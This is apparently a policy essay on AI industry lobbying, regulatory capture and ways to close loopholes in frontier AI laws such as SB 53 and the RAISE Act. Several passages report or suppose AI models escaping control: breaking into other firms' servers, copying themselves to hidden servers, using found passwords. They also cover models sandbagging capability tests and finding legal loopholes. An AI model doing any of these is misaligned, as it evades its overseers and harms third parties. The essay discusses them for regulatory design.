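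## When does industry influence become regulatory capture?

Industry influence becomes regulatory capture when it turns rules away from the public's interest and towards the industry's. Companies that lobby, advise officials or fund candidates are trying to influence the rules, but whether this results in capture depends on how the rules changed and why.

In his classic 1971 account of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler argued that regulation generally serves the industry it covers, and that any industry with enough political power will use the state to keep competitors out. On this account, a developer that asks for strict rules deserves as much suspicion as one that opposes them.

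Stigler's theory makes capture easy to allege, because nearly every rule benefits some company. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test. A critic has to identify the public interest a rule should serve, show that the rule has repeatedly shifted away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended the shift and acted to cause it. They also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no rule, from weak capture, in which the rule still helps but less than it should.

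*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that regulatory capture need not be corrupt. An honest official may adopt the industry's view after hearing little else.

### What have researchers found?

The main interview study is *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* by Wei, Ezell and colleagues. Its lead author was a fellow at the research organisation RAND. In January and February 2024, the team held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, mostly in the United States, including congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. They showed the experts a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most.

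| Form of influence | What it involves | Interviews that identified it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering officials towards certain problems or solutions | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding or access to computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
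| Status | Relying on officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Shaping press coverage | 7 |

Most of the experts did not think the industry had captured US AI policy. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about strict rules that would shut out competitors. Competition came up in only three interviews. One expert thought regulation could hardly add a barrier when a training run costs a billion dollars.

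These opinions come from a small sample of experts interviewed before any of the frontier laws applied. The interviews also show why the strict test is hard to use. The experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they might disagree about whether a given change had harmed the public. A law's stated purpose is usually a safer benchmark.

A newer study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), looks at documents instead of opinions. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. They wanted to know whether companies were gaining control by supplying regulators with most of the evidence.

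The companies' comments contained less evidence than most others. Comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to capture.

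But a company that can meet officials in private has less need to cite sources in its public comments. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that industry has big advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony. Companies may also leave the formal arguments to their trade associations, which cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did.

A third group of researchers searched news coverage of large AI events and identified 27 patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* gives examples such as political donations and officials who own shares in companies they regulate. Such donations and shareholdings are good reasons to look closely at a decision, but they don't show that any rule changed as a result.

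### Who writes the European standards?

Companies have many seats on JTC 21, the committee drafting standards for the EU's AI Act. The committee publishes no membership list, so the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources for people who said they belonged to it. It found 143, of whom 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55% (*Bias baked in*, 2025). Only 13, or 9%, came from civil society.

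In February 2026 the European Commission gave different figures to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions. It cited a survey of the committee in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The two counts may be closer than they look, because the 24 consultants in the campaigners' sample may have described themselves as independent in the survey. Counting them that way would lower the corporate share of the sample to 54 of 143, or 38%. Outsiders cannot check this, and the Commission says even it can see only which national body appointed each expert.

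Even a majority of seats would not meet the strict test. The campaigners' more serious allegation is that large companies multiply their votes by joining the delegations of several countries. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same manager. If that is accurate, it is evidence that a company deliberately tried to steer the committee.

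There is much less evidence that the standards have become weaker than the AI Act requires. The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, told the campaigners that global companies want European standards to stay close to international ones. But the European Commission ruled that the international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, was unsuitable for the Act's quality management duty, partly because it treats risk differently from the Act. An organisation representing small businesses, rather than a large technology company, leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk and quality management.

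On 25 November 2026 the European Ombudsman closed the inquiry, which Corporate Europe Observatory had prompted. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman found no maladministration and said that the Commission reviews the substance of each standard before approving it, but suggested ways to make the process more open. The inquiry was about the Commission's conduct, so it did not clear the companies of coordinating their experts, and capture of the committee remains an allegation.

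### Who had access to the Code of Practice?

Developers had better access than anyone else to the people drafting the EU's Code of Practice. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, written with the German group LobbyControl, draws on interviews with participants and on confidential lobby papers. It describes workshops where model developers met the chairs of the drafting groups. About 350 other organisations could not attend. In their own meetings, these organisations submitted questions through an app and voted on them, and officials usually considered the ten most popular. Civil society groups did not get their own workshop until after the third draft.

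In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) objected that the Commission again gave a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end. Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed developers. Those participants did heavily outnumber developers, but they did not have greater access.

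The clearest change that companies asked for concerned discrimination. Google and Microsoft argued, in identical wording, that developers should not have to assess the risk of "large-scale, illegal discrimination" in every case. The third draft moved this risk to an optional list, and it did not return to the mandatory list, which covers weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

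This case comes closer to meeting the strict test, because the lobby papers show what the companies wanted and the draft moved in that direction. It is harder to decide what the public interest required. The drafters could have moved discrimination because they thought the law required it. The AI Act limits systemic risks to those specific to the most capable models, and a simple hiring tool can discriminate as badly as a frontier model. But the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly mentions harm to fundamental rights. The Ombudsman has separately asked the Commission about possible discrepancies between the Act and the Code, after a complaint from a member of the European Parliament (European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*).

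The companies also had unusual leverage, because the Code is voluntary and would have achieved little if they had refused to sign. Drafters who make concessions to win signatures may still serve the public, since a modest code that most developers follow could protect people better than a strict one they ignore. The drafters also softened the copyright chapter between the second and third drafts, but Meta still refused to sign the Code and xAI rejected that chapter.

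The consultants who helped the AI Office organise the drafting are a separate concern. One of them, Wavestone, won a Microsoft partner award while working on the Code. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that the campaigners planned to complain to the Ombudsman about conflicts of interest. Participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consultants prepared meetings and summarised written comments. A biased summary could have kept an argument from the drafters, but nobody has produced an example.

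### How did New York's RAISE Act shrink?

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and within days technology groups were asking Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it (Bloomberg Government's *NY Gov. Hochul Pressed by Industry to Block Tech Safety Bills*, 2025). The opponents included NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and a lobbying group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*).

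A New York governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that legislators then amend it. In December, Hochul proposed replacing the entire text of the RAISE Act with that of California's SB 53, Lapowsky reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. Legislators resisted and won some provisions back, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

| Subject | Legislature's bill, June 2025 | Governor's proposal, December 2025 | Final amendment, March 2026 |
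|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Test for covering a large developer | Spending on computation | Revenue | Revenue |
| Distilled models | Covered | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |

The act is clearly closer to what developers wanted than the legislature's bill was. It dropped the bill's requirement that developers hold back models they judge unreasonably dangerous, and it exempts well-funded start-ups with little revenue from the main duties.

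Hochul said the bill was not specific enough, which explains some of the changes better than others. The original text covered a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities" to its teacher model, and two developers could honestly measure similarity in different ways. But Hochul could have asked for a clearer definition instead of deleting the clause. Vagueness was an even weaker reason to drop the spending test, which used a specific figure of $100 million.

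A wish to match California's law would explain both deletions. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the result as a step towards more consistent rules and clearer expectations for companies. This benefits companies, and can also benefit the public if developers spend less on paperwork and more on safety.

There is strong evidence that companies influenced the outcome. According to a lawyers' account in the New York Law Journal (2025), technology companies "aggressively asserted their views", which led Governor Hochul to temper the bill. Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, also blamed pressure from large technology companies (Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*). But industry groups asked for a veto and did not get one, and no published record shows which deletions they requested or why Hochul agreed.

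The rewriting of the RAISE Act is therefore a plausible but unproven case of capture. It would be weak capture at most, because New Yorkers are still better protected than they would be without the act. Route Fifty reports that California's SB 53 changed significantly at the request of AI developers before it passed. By copying its text, New York could have adopted concessions that companies had won in California, even if Hochul's only aim was consistency.

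### Does campaign money capture the rules?

Companies and investors also try to influence who writes the rules. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political committees, with more than $100 million. Such committees can raise unlimited sums if they do not coordinate their spending with candidates. Leading the Future made Bores, who was running for Congress, its main target and planned to spend many millions on advertisements against him, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

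The intent and the action are public here, but electing a candidate does not in itself change a rule. Voters choose candidates for many reasons, and each House member has only one of 435 votes. Supporting candidates is also protected political speech in the United States, whatever the donor hopes to gain.

Campaign money could still lead to capture by discouraging politicians from regulating AI, even if nobody has targeted them. Andreessen Horowitz announced in 2023 that it would fund candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. One expert told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. If a legislator then quietly drops a bill, there is no vote to examine, so the best evidence would be a message or a witness showing that fear of the spending was the reason.

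### Why did OpenAI change its mind about SB 53?

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. It wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom about the cost of complying with state rules: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." On 21 August 2026, a month after disclosing that its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to make the law stricter. It wanted developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

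Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the change could create a "moat" around established developers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Fixed costs weigh more on small companies. A monitoring team that costs $10 million a year would take 2% of a developer's annual revenue if that revenue were $500 million, but 0.1% if it were $10 billion. OpenAI was also already paying for such safeguards after the attack, so requiring them by law would add less to its costs than to those of a rival that had not started.

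The argument depends on whom the new duties would cover. If California kept SB 53's $500 million revenue limit, the changes would spare the start-ups Kimura has in mind and fall mainly on OpenAI's large competitors, which can afford to comply. The changes would protect OpenAI from start-ups only if the state extended the duties to smaller developers.

The plainer explanation is that the incident changed the case for regulation. In 2025, the danger of a model escaping during a test was mostly theoretical. By August 2026, it had happened to OpenAI, and existing law had not clearly required a report. The duties OpenAI proposed match what went wrong. OpenAI also had reason to repair its reputation, since state attorneys general were already questioning its conduct.

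These motives can coexist, as Kimura said, and the strict test does not require choosing between them. A rule that protects the public is not capture just because a company profits from it. OpenAI's request would look more like an attempt at capture if the company supported duties that were costly for small developers and had no matching safety benefit, or if it opposed in private what it requested in public. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that publicly favour regulation are much less supportive in private.

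### What separates advice from capture?

Regulators need advice from developers. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) observes that policymakers who recognise their ignorance turn to experts, and that dominant technology companies have a stake in what those experts say. For example, an official who wants developers to monitor models during training needs to know how much computing power monitoring takes, and only companies that have tried it at scale can say. A company that opposes the rule has a reason to give a high figure, and one that wants credit for its safeguards may give a low one.

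Advice is less likely to become capture when other people can see and answer it. By that standard, the developers' workshops on the Code were worse than the public comments Tran and colleagues studied. Anyone can read a public comment and point out mistakes, but participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that the other organisations never received the promised workshop minutes.

Officials also need enough knowledge to reject what they hear. The Commission was able to turn down the international standard because its staff could compare it with the Act. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue over technical details, where they have more data than anyone else and can produce more when they need it.

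Unequal resources make both conditions harder to meet. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*. Many civil society groups had only one or two people to follow the entire drafting of the Code. Even when meetings are open, such a group may have nobody free to read a long technical submission and reply before the deadline.

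## How can the gaps be closed, and at what cost?

Legislators can close most of the gaps, but each fix has a drawback. Under a precise rule, a developer knows exactly where its duty ends, and therefore how to avoid it. A general standard, such as a duty to take reasonable care, is harder to avoid, but nobody knows exactly what it requires until an official or a judge applies it. A company can also challenge it in court as too vague.

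### Rules and standards

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats this choice as one about when a law is given its content. Legislators or officials decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while judges decide much of what a standard requires afterwards. Rules therefore usually cost more to write. Standards cost more to use, because companies have to predict what the words mean and courts have to decide whether they were right. People are also more likely to obey a law if they can find out cheaply what it requires, which favours rules.

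The extra drafting is worthwhile when the conduct is common, because legislators write a rule once and companies use it many times. Suppose a detailed reporting rule costs $900,000 more to write than a general standard but saves $30,000 of legal work on each incident. It pays for itself after 30 incidents. California alleges that OpenAI alone lost control of its agents more than 80 times, so a rule for such events would soon be worth the cost. But legislators could not sensibly write a detailed rule for every way a model might kill thousands of people.

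This calculation leaves out that companies can exploit standards as well as design around rules. A developer knows its own costs better than the state does, so it can exaggerate how expensive a precaution would be. Discussing a California chatbot law, Curl points out that "reasonable" measures often turn out to be whatever most companies already do. Companies then have little reason to do more.

### One duty, drafted two ways

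SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, or if the model also deceived its developer in a way that meets the law's other conditions. A legislature that wanted earlier warnings could write a rule requiring developers to report within 72 hours any case in which a model gains unauthorised access to a computer system outside the company. Or it could write a standard requiring them to report promptly any loss of control that a reasonable developer would consider a serious warning about public safety.

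| Event | Under the rule | Under the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Models break into another company's servers, as at Hugging Face | Report | Report |
| A model copies itself to a hidden server inside the company | No report | Probably report |
| A model gets into a supplier's folder with a password it found, but changes nothing | Report | Reasonable developers could disagree |
| Agents flood an abandoned public wiki with posts | No report if anyone may post there | Reasonable developers could disagree |

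A developer could narrow what the rule covers by asking its business partners to consent in advance to its models accessing their systems, so that no access there counted as unauthorised. This would not work against the standard. But under the standard, the developer first privately decides whether to report, and the state would later have to prove that a reasonable company would have done so.

A law can list the common events precisely and add a general duty to report the rest. To address the objection that this duty is vague, the state could fine a developer for breaching it only if officials had already said that this kind of event counts. The drawback is that a developer could stay silent about the first event of each new kind without being fined.

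### Near misses and internal use

The amendment OpenAI proposed in August 2026 would address part of this gap. It would require developers to watch for behaviour that "could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise" that party's confidential data, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Because of the word "could", the requirement would cover near misses, and it would apply even if nobody were hurt.

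The "and" is less helpful, because a model that broke into a hospital's computers and deleted files without exposing them might not qualify. And because the proposal is about monitoring, a developer might detect a break-in and still have no duty to report it, unless California also changed its definition of a critical safety incident. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* notes that SB 53 already makes developers assess the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight, so the amendment would partly spell out an existing duty.

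New York had a broader definition of a reportable safety incident until it amended the RAISE Act in March 2026. The definition first signed into law included an event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. The amendment brought the Act's definitions closer to California's. Legislators could restore the old wording, though developers would argue about what "demonstrably" means.

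Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report near misses in confidence to a programme run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally does not penalise an unintentional violation that a pilot reports within ten days. The regulator gives up some punishments to learn about more mistakes. A frontier AI law could also offer leniency in exchange for reports, with a short deadline for break-ins at other organisations and a monthly list for minor events inside the laboratory. Officials would need enough staff to review the monthly lists.

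### Duties on developers instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes placing the duties on companies. Its sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The law could then address everything the developer does, including small distilled models, models it never releases, and the protection of valuable research secrets.

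Such a law could avoid the argument over when a model is "substantially modified", because the duty to report would not depend on whether a retrained model was legally new. A developer would report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in the models it was training, storing or running. It would also report big decisions made between those dates.

US regulators already treat banks and insurers this way, because their products change quickly and a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drug regulators look mainly at each product, since a drug rarely changes once it is on the market. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking.

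A developer might try to split its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with such tricks, for example through the tests of common control in banking law. With only five to ten American firms at the frontier, a sham would also be easy to spot. They concede the harder objection that a company spending far less than $1 billion might one day build something very dangerous, and they have no good answer to how the law should deal with such companies.

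New York legislators have borrowed part of the idea. A bill known as RAISE Act 2.0 would also cover developers whose spending on their models passed $1 billion within a three-year period, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. A start-up with no revenue that spent $400 million a year on its models would be covered in its third year. Ball and Ramakrishnan's annual test would never cover it, and New York's current revenue test would exempt it from most duties.

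### Thresholds that officials can change

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advised policymakers to plan for changing both the numbers in a threshold and what it measures. California's officials can only recommend changes to SB 53, whereas the European Commission can itself change the EU's figure.

New York's new office can write further rules and has already settled one vague point. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, its guidance sets quarterly deadlines for summaries of internal risk assessments, although the statute also allows other schedules.

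US export controls on AI chips show how much such a power can achieve. In October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for China, with slower connections. A year later the department changed its criteria to cover both chips. Nvidia developed the H20, and in April 2025 the government imposed a licence requirement on that chip too. Each correction took a year or more, but Congress would probably have been slower.

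Frequent rule changes also burden honest companies. A developer may plan a training run for months and then find that a new threshold covers it. Officials can reduce this burden by announcing changes well in advance, although a developer could use the notice period to finish a large model under the old rule.

Replacing compute with capability tests would invite a different kind of gaming. Yew and colleagues describe how a developer could pick benchmarks on which its model looks weak, or train the model to do badly on purpose, as Volkswagen's cars cut their emissions only during tests. Researchers have already trained language models to change their performance on a benchmark when the prompt contains a password. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if discovering a dangerous ability triggers legal duties, developers have a reason not to look for one.

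### Anti-avoidance clauses

Tax authorities have fought avoision for about a century. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), a taxpayer had set up a company, passed shares through it and dissolved it within days to reduce her tax. The US Supreme Court accepted that she had followed the wording of the statute, but held that Congress had not meant it to cover a transaction with no business purpose. In 2010 Congress wrote a related test into the tax code, with a 20% penalty that doubles if the taxpayer does not disclose the transaction.

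Other countries have a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets tax authorities cancel the benefit of an abusive scheme that no specific rule forbids. Canada adopted one in 1988. In 2005 its Supreme Court ruled that the government must show that a scheme abuses the purpose of the tax provisions, and that the taxpayer wins if the abuse is unclear. The government has since won some cases and lost others. Parliament strengthened the rule in 2024 and added a penalty of 25% of the tax benefit.

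Britain's 2013 rule is deliberately narrow. It applies only if nobody could reasonably regard the scheme as a reasonable course of action, and the tax authority must first ask an independent panel for its opinion. This protects ordinary tax planning but does not stop milder avoidance.

A frontier AI law could let the attorney general treat a model as covered if its developer arranged the training mainly to stay below the compute threshold and the result defeated the law's purpose. The clause would apply to a developer that split a training run between two companies at extra expense. It would seldom apply to distillation, which developers use anyway because small models are cheaper to run. The EU's Digital Markets Act has a similar clause that forbids platforms from splitting up their services to stay below its size thresholds.

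The main difficulty is proof, which would usually have to come from the developer's internal documents. Developers near the threshold would also have to pay for legal advice about conduct that may be innocent. To limit the unfairness, a developer's duties could begin only when the attorney general notified it, with no fine for the earlier period.

### Independent audits

Audits help close the gap left when developers write and apply their own safety frameworks. Illinois will require an annual audit from 2028, but the auditor will mainly check whether the developer followed its own framework, which is easy to do if the framework is vague. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to also compare the developer with the industry's best practice, choose their own tests, and examine the whole company, including its internal models.

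They describe four levels of assurance. The lowest is the best that current practice offers. At that level, an auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the next level, the auditor sees more confidential information and considers risks across the company. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the developer only at the highest level. In January 2026, the top two levels were not yet feasible.

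An audit can also go out of date within days, because developers keep changing their models. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that findings should lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

Several recent bills would control who may be an auditor. Under the federal draft of June 2026, the Department of Commerce would oversee auditors (ABA Banking Journal, *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI*, 2026), and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation would certify them (Tech Times). RAISE Act 2.0 would require auditors to hold a state licence (StateScoop, *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*, 2026). In June, two California legislators proposed standards for independent assessments of AI models (Webster, *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills*, 2026).

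A licence does not create expertise, and experts move between AI developers and the organisations that oversee them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists contributors who have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. These would protect independence but further shrink the supply of auditors.

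New York is also paying for public expertise. Its new research centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state review safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Developers do not choose this reviewer, whereas in Illinois they choose their own auditor.

### Default duties

When a technical standard is late, a law can impose a simple duty until the standard is ready. The US Congress did this for hazardous waste in 1984. It banned companies from disposing of untreated waste on land after certain dates unless the Environmental Protection Agency had set treatment standards by then. The ban gave companies a reason to want the standards on time, and the agency finished the last main set in May 1990, the month of the final deadline.

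The European Commission's first proposal for the Digital Omnibus instead created an incentive to delay standards, because late standards would have postponed the duties. With a default duty, a company selling software that ranks job applicants might have to publish its own accuracy tests until a European standard specified which tests to use. A state could treat an update as "substantially modified" whenever the developer's own tests put the model in a higher danger category, until officials wrote a better definition.

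A default is bound to be crude. It may demand too much of some companies, through no fault of theirs, and too little of others. A hard deadline may also push regulators to approve a poor standard. Defaults work better for duties such as keeping records, where a mistake wastes money but does little other harm, than for a ban on selling a product.

### Consumer law and larger fines

General consumer law already covers some conduct that the frontier laws miss, and California is relying on it in its suit against OpenAI. A developer cannot avoid consumer law by training a model with fewer than 10^26 operations. The White House's preemption proposal would also leave such laws in place. New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, as the National Law Review's guide to the RAISE Act notes.

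Consumer law is a useful backstop against false promises and harmful testing, but a poor substitute for a duty to report. It mostly works after something has gone wrong, and it is strongest against companies that mislead people. A developer that says nothing about its unreleased models is hard to accuse of deception, so developers might publish less if states relied on consumer law alone.

RAISE Act 2.0 would increase the fines for breaking the frontier law to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. A repeat violation that lasted 30 days could cost $90 million, compared with $3 million under the current act. According to PYMNTS, a senior officer would also have to certify the company's filings, and developers would report every quarter on research carried out by AI. StateScoop says the bill could also limit the computing resources that AI companies use.

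Daily fines reduce the benefit of delay, but they also make honest mistakes more expensive. A developer that misread "substantially modified" for 30 days could owe $30 million for a first violation. A state that raises its fines this far should define its terms or let developers request an advance ruling, with no fines while they wait.

### Can AI find loopholes faster than legislators close them?

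Experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that fixing loopholes one at a time might not close them all. A model was given a set of rules, how its results would be scored, and the fixes made so far. It proposed a plan, and a second model worked out the consequences and scored them. Each time a plan exploited a loophole, the system wrote a fix and added it to the rules. The researchers ran five of the simulations for 100 rounds, and the model was still finding loopholes at the end. Many fixes had banned the wording of a trick but still allowed the mechanism behind it.

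In the simulation of US drug patent law, the model first found a loophole that Congress closed in 2003, 19 years after passing the original act. It then found the payments that drug companies used to delay cheaper rivals. The Supreme Court opened those payments to antitrust challenge in 2013. Some of the model's later fixes resembled bills that Congress has not passed.

Making penalties up to 20 times larger delayed the model's first discovery of a loophole but hardly changed how many it found, presumably because a plan that obeys the rules avoids most penalties. Four other models rediscovered between 46% and 52% of the known loopholes. All four were small enough for researchers to train on their own, so the leading commercial models could well find more.

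The experiments do not show that AI can outpace a real legislature. A single commercial language model both simulated the consequences and decided whether a plan matched a known loophole. It agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 sampled matches, but both tasks simplify how institutions behave. More importantly, the simulation had no equivalent of the judges who called Ford's rear seats a sham. A plan that broke none of the written fixes could succeed even if a court would have rejected it for defeating the law's purpose.

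Legislators can use the same method to test a bill. For example, they could give a model SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, reward it for lawfully reporting as little as possible, and see whether its strategies exploit the fact that stolen weights count only if someone is hurt. Liu and colleagues recommend testing rules this way before they take effect, but stress that human experts must check every supposed loophole. When the researchers asked the model to review its own strategies, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative.

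A legislature can run such tests before it publishes a bill, while most companies must wait to see the text. But companies know their own operations better and need only one loophole that works. Yew and colleagues suggest that loopholes may be inherent in written law, so drafters who learn of forty ways around a bill should not simply add a clause for each. If most of the loopholes depend on one definition, drafters can rewrite that definition. If the loopholes have little in common, a general duty or an anti-avoidance clause will probably work better than a longer list of specific clauses.
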